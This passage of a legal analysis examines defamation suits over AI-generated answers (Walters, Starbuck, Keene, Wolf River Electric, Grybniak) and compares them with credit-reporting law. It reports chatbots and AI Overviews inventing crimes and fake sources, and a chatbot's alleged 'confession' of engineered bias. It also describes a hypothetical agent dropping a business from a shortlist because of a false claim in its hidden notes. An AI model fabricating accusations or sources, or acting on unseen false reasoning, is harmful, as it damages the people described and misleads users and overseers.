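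The ruling therefore leaves room for a claimant with better evidence. In a report quoted in OpenAI's brief, White maintained that it was "not technically feasible" for a provider to monitor the accuracy of answers written within seconds. That was easier to accept for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Riehl used, because it had no internet connection and so no page to compare its answer with. The AI Overviews of 2026 come with their source pages, so a program can compare the two, as one did in the audit by Xu and colleagues. An expert for Acme could also point to programs that stop when a name is ambiguous. But Goldman sees a problem with judging care by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that practice, while smaller developers may be unable to keep up with it.

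Cason treated Walters as a public figure, at least for this subject, so Walters had to prove actual malice, an even harder test. Cason found that OpenAI had tried to prevent such errors and had warned users about them. Nothing suggested that anyone at the company had known of the text before Riehl saw it.

Walters's claim for damages failed because he testified that he had suffered no harm. American law often presumes harm when somebody falsely accuses a person of a crime, but Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that his testimony rebutted the presumption. OpenAI's brief adds that he had told friends about the "massive publicity" the lawsuit was bringing him. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because Georgia requires a claimant to request a correction first and he had never contacted OpenAI. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons for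 later ones. That seems right, since Walters also had no expert, and the only person who read the story did not believe it.

### Starbuck and the 22 outputs

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and political activist from Tennessee, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 after complaining many times. He had already sued Meta over its AI and settled. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

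Adams did not decide whether Starbuck's allegations are true, because at this stage a judge has to assume that they are and ask whether they could amount to a valid claim. She also did not rule on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can.

Starbuck's account begins in December 2023, when he found that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged the company, its chief executive and one of its leading scientists. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Adams records that Starbuck sent letters about the problem on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and that they reached Google's legal department.

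The claim rests on 22 outputs that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after those letters. The outputs included accusations that Starbuck had committed sexual assault, raped a minor, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, and shot a man in the leg. Four placed him in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the AI also made up the sources it cited. Google has not argued that any of the accusations is true.

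### A chatbot as a witness against its maker

The accusations count as published only if somebody other than Starbuck received them. As recipients, he referred in general terms to his children and colleagues, and described two people who had approached him in 2025. One was a woman who asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed that he had taken part in the riot. He also cited a figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him, which Google's own AI had given in answer to questions.

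Starbuck's most dramatic evidence of actual malice also came from the AI, which he alleges admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he could not describe its AI as a habitual source of falsehoods and then ask the court to believe these two statements. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the alleged admission.

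Google's objection is good, because a chatbot does not normally have access to other users' conversations or its makers' motives and may well have invented both the figure and the confession. But Adams could not weigh probabilities, since Delaware law required only that success be possible. Rejecting the statements would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour before anyone had seen evidence. She held it possible that the AI had tracked its users and counted them correctly, and that it could examine its own design and report on it accurately. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" and left it for later investigation.

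She relied heavily on the figure of 2.8 million users, inferring that if that many people received something false about Starbuck, some of them probably received one of the 22 outputs. She acknowledged that he might find this hard to prove, and that he might be the only person who received the outputs. Volokh had noticed the same weakness when the suit began, and in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) he distinguished people who might have been deceived about Starbuck from people who already knew about the false answers and were investigating them. An answer to an investigator would be much like the one Riehl got. Google's records, if it kept them, could show who asked the questions and how, and Starbuck can now demand to see them.

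### Why Adams set Walters aside

Google relied heavily on the Georgia ruling. Adams answered that Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, when she knew what Riehl had read, what warnings he had seen and what he had thought. That ruling did not require a claimant to set out such details at the start, when the provider holds most of them. Delaware law also differs from the Georgia ruling in that the claimant must show that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, but not that the recipient believed it.

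She declined to rely on Google's warnings for a similar reason. Starbuck's complaint did not mention them, and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit. Google asked her to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting a fact without proof. She refused because she could not tell what warning had appeared, how prominently it had appeared, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. She also noted that Google had cited no case on whether a warning protects a company accused of spreading falsehoods on purpose.

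To prove actual malice in Delaware, a claimant must show that the people in the organization who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Starbuck will eventually have to identify such people at Google. For now, Adams accepted that he might be able to prove that the two letters identified the same false statements and reached the employees who police the AI's output, and that those employees could have acted but did nothing. Neither side had shown her the letters, so she did not know what they contained. Google objected that its legal department was the wrong recipient. Adams was not convinced that the department had no responsibility for the AI's output, since running such a system is a team effort.

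She let the older posts about Bard count too, since Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a design. The allegation about made-up sources also helped Starbuck, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice.

Finally, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and required proof of harm. Adams found that emotional distress would be enough under that law, and Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family. She therefore did not have to choose between the two states' laws.

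Starbuck's success so far is weak evidence of how his case will end. Walters got past the same stage in January 2024 and lost sixteen months later. Unlike Walters, however, Starbuck has a record of complaints made before the statements he is suing over.

### Keene and the life sentence

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in a federal court in Chicago. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes his allegations. He alleges that in late May 2025, AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later as serving life for the murders of three women. Keene denies that the Wikipedia article said this. In *Black Bird* he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison. Pages about the case naturally name both men, so the overviews may have confused them and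 given Keene the other man's sentence.

Keene complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologized privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of Keene's case to proceed. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene is a limited public figure, someone prominent in connection with a particular subject, and so has to prove actual malice. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which is a higher standard than Delaware's. Keene's partial success may therefore mean slightly more than Starbuck's, although both rulings came before any evidence was considered.

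The amended complaint that Keene filed on 14 October adds four statements from 2026, some more useful to him than others. On 15 June, more than a year after his first complaint, an overview again described him as serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. That is essentially the falsehood for which he says Google had apologized. The other three called him a drug and gun dealer, a former drug "kingpin", and a man sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin, but he does not appear to deny a drug conviction, so Google can argue that these three are close enough to the truth. The complaint is also carelessly drafted. Its first page puts the claim at no less than $2.5 million, but it later asks for "$250.000.000", with periods instead of commas.

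### How much a warning is worth

According to the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026), Google argued in January 2026 that its AI Overviews could not have defamed Keene because their disclaimers mean that ordinary users would not take them as fact. Durkin did not accept this as a reason to end the case. Bot Mutiny reports that he found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

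Goldman argues that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability in Walters, the whole category of AI libel litigation is moot. The Georgia ruling does not quite go that far, since Cason relied on the general warnings together with ChatGPT's specific statement that it could not open the document. But she also counted the warnings as part of OpenAI's reasonable care and as evidence against actual malice, so they helped the company on every question except damages.

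The precedents in OpenAI's brief vary in how closely they fit AI disclaimers. In one, a Pennsylvania case, the authors hedged the statements themselves with phrases such as "we believe" and "we do not know", so a reader could see which claims were doubtful. A New York case is closer to what AI companies need, because the publication carried a general disclaimer about the accuracy of its information. "AI can make mistakes" is also a general disclaimer. It applies equally to the correct sentence about Acme's address and the false one about a fraud suit, so it gives the user no reason to doubt one more than the other.

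A general warning may still be a good reason to refuse compensation to a user who relied on the answer, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse it to Acme, which never saw the warning and could not have acted on it. The warning is nevertheless relevant to Acme's claim, because defamation depends on what readers would understand. Evidence could settle whether readers actually discount AI answers.

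### Section 230

American websites have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, that neither company used in the rulings on Walters and Starbuck. The section provides that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) explains that, in ordinary search, someone libelled by a blog post can sue the blogger but cannot sue Google for listing the post. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

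Section 230's protection is stronger than the European hosting exemption that Google invoked in Munich, which a host can lose by ignoring a complaint. American courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997 that a service keeps its immunity even after someone has told it that a post is false. If Section 230 covered AI answers, the letters and posts that Starbuck and Keene sent would not help them in court.

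Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. They reason from the statute's definition of a content provider. When ChatGPT writes that Walters embezzled money, the claim comes from OpenAI's own system and not from a blogger or newspaper, so OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating it.

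A provider could answer that its system, like a search engine, only processes what other people have written. Courts have often asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and have not treated mere selection or editing as enough. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because a Google result placed his name next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case reported in the same volume. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though its software had chosen the excerpt and joined its parts. To a reader, that result was almost as damaging as an AI overview that confuses two people.

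This argument is strongest where an AI answer accurately repeats a false source. If a rival has written that Acme uses banned materials, the rival created the libel and the AI added little except new wording. The argument is almost hopeless for pure inventions, such as the accusation against Walters, because no one else wrote them. Cases where the AI mixes up two people fall in between. Google could cite *O'Kroley*, and the claimant could reply that an AI summary states the conclusion, whereas an excerpt that puts two names side by side leaves the reader to draw it.

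In the two lawsuits that Volokh counted as the eighth and ninth, the claimants allege another kind of error, that AI summaries of published documents overstated the accusations in them. Volokh notes that people often bring such claims against newspapers. A newspaper that turns "the regulator alleges" into "he stole" is responsible for the overstatement, and it is hard to see why responsibility should be different when software makes the same change.

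Section 230 has not been tested in Walters or Starbuck. OpenAI did not raise it in its summary judgment brief in Walters, and Google did not include it among its three arguments in Starbuck, the Delaware case. Whether the statute covers text that an AI composes seems to remain open. The companies have not explained their choice, but they may prefer to leave the question open because a clear defeat would help every later claimant.

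### How a company can know that the next answer will be false

If Section 230 does not apply, a public figure's case depends on what the defendant knew, and The Volokh Conspiracy stresses that the knowledge must be the company's, not the AI's. OpenAI likewise argued that nobody on its staff had known about the answer Riehl received. Taken alone, this reasoning gives a provider whose staff read none of its answers more protection than a newspaper whose editors read every article.

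Knowing that a model sometimes errs is not enough to make a company liable. Newspapers also know that they will print some mistakes, and Cason reasoned that holding a company liable for this general knowledge would amount to strict liability. But Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a company could be liable, even under the actual malice standard, if someone has alerted it that its software regularly produces specific false statements about a person and it does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop them.

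Actual malice concerns what the provider knew about the truth of the statement, so a provider does not answer the charge by objecting that it still does not know what the model will write next. Once Google had looked into Keene's complaint, it would have had no doubt that he was not serving a life sentence, even though it could not know whether the next overview would claim that he was. Similarly, a printer who ships a print run knowing that one copy in fifty contains a libellous page knows that the page is false, even if he can't say which customer will get it. Neither Starbuck's case nor Keene's has yet tested this reasoning on evidence.

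How often the error recurs still affects what response is reasonable. The day after Riehl's conversation, he and Walters both re-entered his prompts, and neither got the accusation again. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the error had been momentary, but two clean attempts are weak evidence that a problem has gone away. If ChatGPT produced the accusation in one of every ten attempts and each man tried once, neither would see it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), yet a thousand people entering the same prompts would get about a hundred accusations. A provider that receives a complaint could easily run several hundred attempts.

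Starbuck's case raises the question of how specific a complaint has to be. If his letters mentioned the Capitol riot, then four of the later outputs repeated a falsehood that Google had already been told about. The story about shooting a man in the leg appeared in October, and unless the AI had produced it before, no letter could have warned of it. Google would then have known that its tools kept inventing crimes for Starbuck, but not that they would invent this one. That should arguably be enough for recklessness. A company that has seen its system fabricate repeated accusations against one man has reason to doubt the next one, and it can check or withhold answers about him without shutting down the model for everyone else. This knowledge is much narrower than the kind Cason rejected.

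It is also uncertain how long a complaint counts against a provider. Providers replace their models often, and Google argued that Starbuck's complaints about Bard had no bearing on Gemini. If complaints did not carry over to new models, Keene would have to search for his own name after each release and complain again. A provider can prevent this at little cost by keeping the complaints it has confirmed and testing each new model against them.

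Volokh has argued that an AI company could owe private claimants proven damages for a negligently designed system. On that theory, Acme could sue over the first false answer. Acme would need an expert, which Walters did not have, to describe the checks a careful provider would have made. It would also need to show lost business because a company, unlike Starbuck, cannot rely on emotional distress.

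## Wolf River Electric: a business that says it lost customers

Walters, Starbuck and Keene sued over their reputations. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, with 200 staff according to Haynes Boone, is suing Google over both its reputation and specific contracts that it says customers cancelled because of an AI Overview. According to the company's *Summons* (2025), which contains the full complaint, employees noticed on about 2 September 2024 that Google was telling people the Minnesota attorney general had sued the company. There was no such lawsuit.

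The first overview quoted in the complaint appeared with four links and cited "recent news reports" as its source. It described a current lawsuit over false promises of savings, high-pressure selling and "tricking homeowners into signing binding contracts with hidden fees".

### What the cited pages contained

Two of the links led to a press release from the attorney general and an article by the radio station KROC, both from April 2022, about a real lawsuit. The press release lists ten parties and KROC names several sales companies and lenders, but neither mentions Wolf River. Another link led to a Minnesota Star Tribune article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees for solar panels. That article did mention Wolf River, and in the excerpt shown by Google, a man contacts the company because he heard its radio advertisements. But the attorney general was suing four lenders over those fees,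 and Wolf River does not lend money. The last link led to a customer's review on Angie's List, a site for rating tradespeople, that complained about a damaged roof.

Google's AI probably found Wolf River's name in an article about a lawsuit and added the company to the defendants. This is a case of mixed identity, even though the companies' names are nothing alike. It would have been much easier to catch than a mix-up between two companies named Acme Roofing, because a program comparing the overview with its sources would not have found Wolf River on any list of defendants.

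Similar searches produced other versions. One dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024, when the attorney general did sue the four lenders. Several encouraged readers to complain to the attorney general's office, and Wolf River says some customers did. Google's autocomplete led people to these answers by suggesting searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". A note that generative AI was experimental appeared only if the reader clicked "Show more".

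A Google spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had "acted quickly to fix it". But a search in November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, still produced the claim, according to *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times report.

### Four customers and a claim for at least $110 million

The complaint describes four customers who left within nine days in March 2025.

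| Date | Lost business | Price | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Contract for 32 panels | $39,680 | Lawsuits that came up when he googled the company |
| 4 March | Proposal, not yet accepted | $26,400 | Online research showing a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| 5 March | Contract for 104 panels | $150,000 | Google's statements, which the chief executive had told the customer were false |
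| 11 March | A non-profit's solar and lighting projects | $174,044 | "Several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office |

These add up to about $390,000, but Wolf River's total claim is far larger. A federal ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) mentions a letter that put the damage for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and a later estimate of $110 million to $210 million.

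The complaint lists no cancellations from 2024, although The Star reports that sales staff noticed an unusual number late that year. At the price of the first contract in the table, $24.7 million corresponds to more than 600 lost installations. The Star describes the $24.7 million as lost sales, which differ from lost profit because the company does not have to buy panels for a customer who cancels.

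### Back in state court

Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court. A defendant from another state can move such a case to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake, but it must do so within 30 days of when it could first tell that the case qualified. The complaint asked for "in excess of $50,000" on each defamation claim. It came with the letter claiming $24.7 million on 14 March 2025, and Google did not try to move the case until 9 June.

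Google cited an earlier case in which a letter recommending a payment of $6.5 million had not started the time limit for moving the case to federal court. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Wolf River's letter, unlike that one, stated a definite loss, and he sent the case back to state court. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that large companies usually prefer federal court, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. The ruling did not address whether Google had defamed anyone.

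No court had publicly ruled on the merits of the Wolf River case by early December 2026. Quinn Emanuel lists the return to state court as the latest step, and Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of Eugene Volokh's posts on AI libel cases, has nothing later on the case.

### Is Wolf River a private figure?

Volokh thinks Wolf River is probably not a public figure. He thinks this and its evidence of financial loss make its case considerably stronger than some earlier ones. If he is right, Wolf River will generally need to show only negligence, not a higher degree of fault. It could then argue that a careful provider would have checked whether the company was named among the defendants before saying the state was suing it.

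Minnesota law may be less favourable to companies than this suggests. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the state's supreme court held that a corporation suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerned a matter of legitimate public interest in the area. A lawsuit by the attorney general against the state's largest solar contractor would presumably be such a matter. But to benefit from this rule, Google would probably have to present itself as a media company reporting on Wolf River, which would be hard to reconcile with its argument in Munich that it was only indirectly responsible for the content of its overviews.

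If Wolf River had to prove actual malice, the date Google learned of the error would matter a great deal. The Star reports that the company tried Google's correction tools before suing, but the complaint does not describe any such attempt, and all four customers left before Google received the complaint. The November 2025 overview is better evidence that Google knew, but to rely on it, Wolf River would need to find customers who left because of the later statements.

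The documented losses may also let Wolf River recover damages without proving actual malice. When a statement concerns a public matter, even a private claimant usually has to prove actual malice to receive presumed damages, which are compensation without proof of loss. Bot Mutiny notes that Keene's amended complaint has a single count of defamation per se, the category in which courts traditionally presume harm. Wolf River also claims defamation per se, but if it is a private figure, it could recover its provable losses by showing only negligence.

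### How to prove that a false statement cost a sale

To recover the price of a lost contract, or part of it, a business has to establish several facts in turn.

1. The false text was on the screen at the time, which dated copies can show. The version quoted first in Wolf River's complaint can't be the one that employees saw in September 2024 if Google's date for the Star Tribune article, November 2024, is correct.
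2. The customer read it. Somebody sent a Wolf River salesperson a screenshot on 5 March, though the complaint does not make clear whether this was the customer who cancelled that day. The non-profit mentioned lawsuits but, as far as the complaint shows, did not mention Google.
3. The customer did not get the claim from someone else. On 27 February a Reddit user had written that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and the company says that competitors were repeating the story too. American courts often hold the original speaker responsible for repetition that it could have foreseen, but Wolf River would have to show that these people had relied on Google. The complaint does not help itself by also asserting that the statements appear only on Google's platform.
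4. The customer would otherwise have bought. A signed contract is good evidence of this, and an unaccepted proposal is weaker. Google can point to other reasons for leaving, such as Wolf River's rating of 2.9 on Angie's List in March 2025.
5. The business lost a particular amount of profit. That means subtracting the panels, labour and other costs it avoided from the contract price.

Most people who saw the overview and chose another installer would never have told Wolf River, so the company has to estimate the profit it lost on them. It can multiply the number of potential customers who saw the claim by the share who would otherwise have bought, the share of those buyers the claim put off, and the average profit on a sale. Suppose 10,000 potential customers saw the claim, 5% of them would have bought, and the claim put off a fifth of those. Wolf River would have lost 100 sales, or $800,000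 at a profit of $8,000 each. If the claim put off half of them, the loss would be $2 million.

Google may have records of how often the overview appeared. The share of viewers it put off hiring Wolf River is harder to establish, but the company could compare its sales with those of similar installers over the same months, or run a survey that shows the overview to only some participants.

### When an agent silently leaves the company out

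Suppose a homeowner asks an agent for the three best solar installers nearby. The agent writes in its working notes that the attorney general is suing Wolf River, drops the company and returns three other names. The homeowner has never heard of Wolf River and has no reason to contact it, so the company doesn't know it may have lost a sale.

Wolf River could test the agent, for example by having it choose repeatedly among the same five bids, with the company's real name on one of them in half the runs and an invented name on it in the rest. If the agent picked that bid in 10% of runs under the real name and 40% under the invented one, the real name would clearly be losing the company work. But the test would not show why, or whether any real customer had received such a shortlist.

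The agent's logs might contain the false sentence, though a model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain its choices. The provider or deployer has those logs and may delete them. Wolf River would probably have to sue to see them, but without them it would have little to put in a complaint.

Even with the logs, it is doubtful that anyone has published a statement in the legal sense. Publication has traditionally required a person who understands the statement, so a letter that nobody opens does not defame anyone. No American court appears to have decided whether a program can count as the recipient. According to Haynes Boone, OpenAI argued in Walters that even an answer read by a journalist was not a publication. The court let the case proceed without explaining why, so its order did not settle the point.

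Wolf River could compare the agent to a human assistant. If an assistant reads a libellous letter and crosses a company off the list, the libel has been published, because the assistant read it. This comparison works best when one company's system sends the claim to another's, for example when a search service reports the supposed lawsuit to a separate shopping agent. It works badly when a single model makes up the claim and acts on it, because the claim has not reached anyone else. A program is also not a member of the community in which Wolf River has a reputation. Defamation law therefore probably does not cover the lost sale as long as no person reads the notes.

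Some agents let users open a summary of their reasoning, and a false sentence in that summary counts as published once a homeowner reads it. This would give providers a legal reason to hide their agents' reasoning, which would make errors even harder to find for the people and businesses they misdescribe.

A shortlist can also imply an accusation. If the agent says it removed every installer facing a government lawsuit, and the homeowner knows that Wolf River was a candidate, leaving Wolf River off the list falsely implies that the government is suing it.

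If providers are liable for what their AI tools say about businesses, they could start leaving more businesses out without telling anyone. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will become cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses. That is plausible, because a provider can avoid a defamation claim by leaving a business out. A provider can also avoid one by warning readers about possible confusion. After the Munich publishers complained, Google's overviews began to include a warning about the company with the similar name.

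Wolf River also relies on the Minnesota Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which lets a court order a company to stop disparaging a business even if the business can't prove lost profits. This would help a firm that can show false statements but no cancelled contracts. But the Act concerns misleading representations, so it is unlikely to cover a note that nobody saw.

### Accurate sources and a false summary

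The two suits Volokh described in Reason in June 2026 concern a real legal case that AI systems allegedly misreported. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X.AI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him and his company, Opporty, of raising about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors through an unregistered and fraudulent sale of crypto tokens. A court found that the sale had broken the registration rules but did not decide whether there had been fraud, because the facts were in dispute. The parties then settled, and Grybniak accepted a $100,000 penalty and an injunction without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations.

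According to Grybniak, AI answers misreported this as a fraud judgment against him. One cited a federal court ruling for the claim that he "committed securities fraud and related violations". Another described him as "legally held responsible" for material misrepresentations and deceptive conduct. He alleges that such answers continued after he told both companies about the errors.

Such an answer can be false even when every source behind it is accurate. The SEC did accuse him of fraud, and a court did rule against him. The error is in combining the two and presenting the ruling as a finding of fraud.

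Google and X.AI may argue that the answers were substantially true. American courts forgive inaccuracies if the exact truth would have left readers with much the same opinion of the person, so wrongly giving the penalty as $110,000 would not by itself make an answer defamatory. But a finding of fraud is more serious than an accusation followed by a settlement. The companies could reply that the injunction rests partly on what the SEC calls antifraud provisions. Grybniak responds that those provisions require only negligence, whereas most readers would take "committed securities fraud" to mean deliberate deceit. He seems to have the better argument about that phrase. The other AI answer is closer to the truth, because one of the provisions does concern untrue statements to investors, but no court found that he had made any.

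Newspapers are also protected when they publish fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. Even if AI providers could claim this protection, it would probably not cover a summary that presents an accusation as a verdict.

Omissions are harder to judge. "The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud" is true, but it omits that he settled without admitting fraud and that no court found any. Courts generally ask whether including the missing fact would have substantially changed the meaning. A single sentence about the accusation might pass that test, but a long account of his legal troubles that left out the outcome would be more likely to fail.

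A true statement can also mislead because of where it appears. One overview named Wolf River among the companies that the attorney general had sued, then said his office had obtained consent judgments returning over $300,000 to consumers. Those judgments involved other companies, but mentioning them there suggested that Wolf River had paid too.

Wolf River separately claims defamation by implication, although the overviews stated most of its listed examples outright. This claim could also depend on whether Wolf River is a private or public figure. In *Diesen v. Hessburg* (1990), Minnesota's supreme court held that a public official generally cannot sue over a false implication drawn from true statements. A federal appeals court later concluded in *Toney v. WCCO* (1996) that private claimants in Minnesota can. Some courts elsewhere also require evidence that the publisher intended or endorsed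 the implication. An editor's choice of headline can be such evidence, but no editor at Google arranged the sentences about Wolf River.

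## Credit and company reports: older rules for firms that compile files on others

Long before AI agents existed, credit agencies collected facts about people and firms and reported them privately to paying customers who had to decide whether to lend, hire or sell. The third party described usually never saw the report. American courts at first treated false reports as ordinary defamation. Since 1970 a federal statute has also regulated agencies that report on individuals, and several of its rules address problems that Acme Roofing and Wolf River Electric have today.

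### A false bankruptcy report to five subscribers

On 26 July 1976 the credit reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a construction contractor in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. According to the US Supreme Court's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the report was false and grossly misrepresented the firm's assets and liabilities. A former Greenmoss employee had filed the petition, and a 17-year-old student whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to review bankruptcy filings had attributed it to Greenmoss. Dun & Bradstreet routinely checked such reports with the businesses concerned, but it did not check this one.

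Greenmoss's president heard about the report the same day from the firm's bank and asked Dun & Bradstreet for a correction and the names of the subscribers. According to a summary reproduced in Duncan (2025), *Oyez on Dun & Bradstreet*, the company told the five subscribers that a former employee had filed for bankruptcy and that Greenmoss "continued in business as usual", but it refused to give Greenmoss their names. Greenmoss sued, and a Vermont jury awarded it $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

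The Supreme Court had to decide whether Greenmoss could keep that money without proving actual malice. In 1974 the Court had held that the First Amendment bars presumed and punitive damages without that proof, but five of the nine justices upheld the award. Justice Powell, writing for three of them, limited the 1974 rule to matters of public concern. In his view, the credit report did not qualify because it interested only Dun & Bradstreet and its customers, and because the five subscribers had promised not to pass it on. He also thought libel suits were unlikely to deter a profitable business from selling credit reports.

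Justice Powell's opinion in *Greenmoss* relied on the subject and setting of the statement, so an AI provider can't escape the ruling just by calling itself a media company. Vermont's highest court had reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't protect distributors of information that are not media companies, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dun and Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc. (1985)* describes the case that way.

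An agent's answer to one homeowner is more like Dun & Bradstreet's report than a newspaper article. If a court agreed, and state law presumed harm from a false accusation of dishonesty or insolvency, Acme could recover damages without proving that it lost the roofing job, the hardest part of its case to prove. Acme would still have to show that the statement was false. It would probably also have to show that the provider was careless, though the justices did not settle that question.

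The comparison is weaker for AI Overviews, because Google shows them to anyone who types the query and nobody promises to keep them confidential. Some accusations are also of public concern even when only one person hears them, probably including the one against Wolf River. Providers might also invoke the conditional privilege that many states give credit agencies to report to customers with a legitimate interest in the information. An agency loses this privilege if it acts maliciously or recklessly. A homeowner choosing a roofer has such an interest, so if courts extended the privilege to AI agents, Acme would again have to prove something close to actual malice.

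### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Greenmoss learned of its report by luck. Congress had already decided, in passing the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970, that individuals should not have to depend on luck. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice recount the history in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which they wrote for job applicants suing the hiring-software company Eightfold. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, told the Senate about a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and much of the material came from neighbours.

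The Act protects only individuals, so it would not have helped Greenmoss and does not help Acme Roofing. But its rules show what a legislature can require of a business that describes other people for money.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The agency supplies reports only for listed purposes, such as credit, insurance or employment, and checks who is asking | Snooping |
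| Accuracy | The agency follows reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" | Invention, mixed identity, distortion |
| Age limits | The agency drops most negative items after seven years, though not criminal convictions | Outdated data |
| Disclosure | On request, the agency shows people their file, its sources and the recent recipients | Files that the described party cannot see |
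| Disputes | The agency investigates, normally within 30 days, and corrects or deletes what it cannot verify | Falsehoods that survive a complaint |
| Rejection | An employer gives an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it; a lender names the agency afterwards | Silent rejection |

An agency that followed reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy has a defence even if the report was wrong. A careless agency owes the person's actual losses. One that willfully broke the Act owes $100 to $1,000 per violation without proof of loss, and possibly punitive damages. In exchange, the Act shields agencies from most defamation suits over information they disclose under it, unless they acted with malice or intended harm.

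After deleting a disputed item, an agency may restore it only if whoever supplied it certifies that it is accurate, and the agency must tell the person within five business days of restoring it. The agency must also have procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing. Google has no comparable duty toward James Keene, who says the false claim about a life sentence came back more than a year after his first complaint.

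Agencies do not always investigate properly. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose card issuer had credited late fees back to her account, but whose credit report still showed a growing unpaid balance. Three agencies kept reporting the debt after she disputed it. A federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss her claim that they had not reasonably reinvestigated. If she is right, a deadline alone is not enough, because an agency can meet it while doing very little.

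### How TransUnion turned customers into possible terrorists

The best-known case under the Act concerned mistaken identity. TransUnion, one of the three large American credit agencies, sold lenders an extra service called Name Screen. When a lender ordered a credit report, software compared the applicant's first and last names with the Treasury's OFAC list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom American businesses may not deal. If both names matched, TransUnion marked the applicant as a "potential match". According to the opinion in *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, it compared no other data, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people.

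Checking dates of birth, which credit files normally contain, would have cleared many of them. TransUnion also had ample warning, because in 2010 a federal appeals court had upheld a verdict against it for placing an alert on the file of Sandra Cortez, who was 27 years older than the listed woman with a similar name.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer saw the alert and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, it sent a copy that left out the alert and explained the alert in a separate letter. He sued on behalf of everyone TransUnion had treated this way over about seven months, a group of 8,185 people according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken the Act and awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court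 cut to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court then removed most of the class by five votes to four. The majority held that federal courts can award damages only to people who have suffered concrete harm, even if Congress has given others a right to sue. To decide what counts as concrete, it looked for a similar harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Constitutional Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Class-Action Suits Under FCRA* explains that the majority chose the damage to reputation that defamation law protects against.

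The majority used that comparison to divide the class in two. TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports containing alerts about 1,853 people, who could sue over the inaccuracy. As the Federalist Society notes, the other 6,332 had agreed that no creditor received their reports during the period. The majority likened the files of this second group, 77% of the class, to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, and held that the mere risk of a later report did not justify damages. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that violating a right Congress had given to each individual was injury enough.

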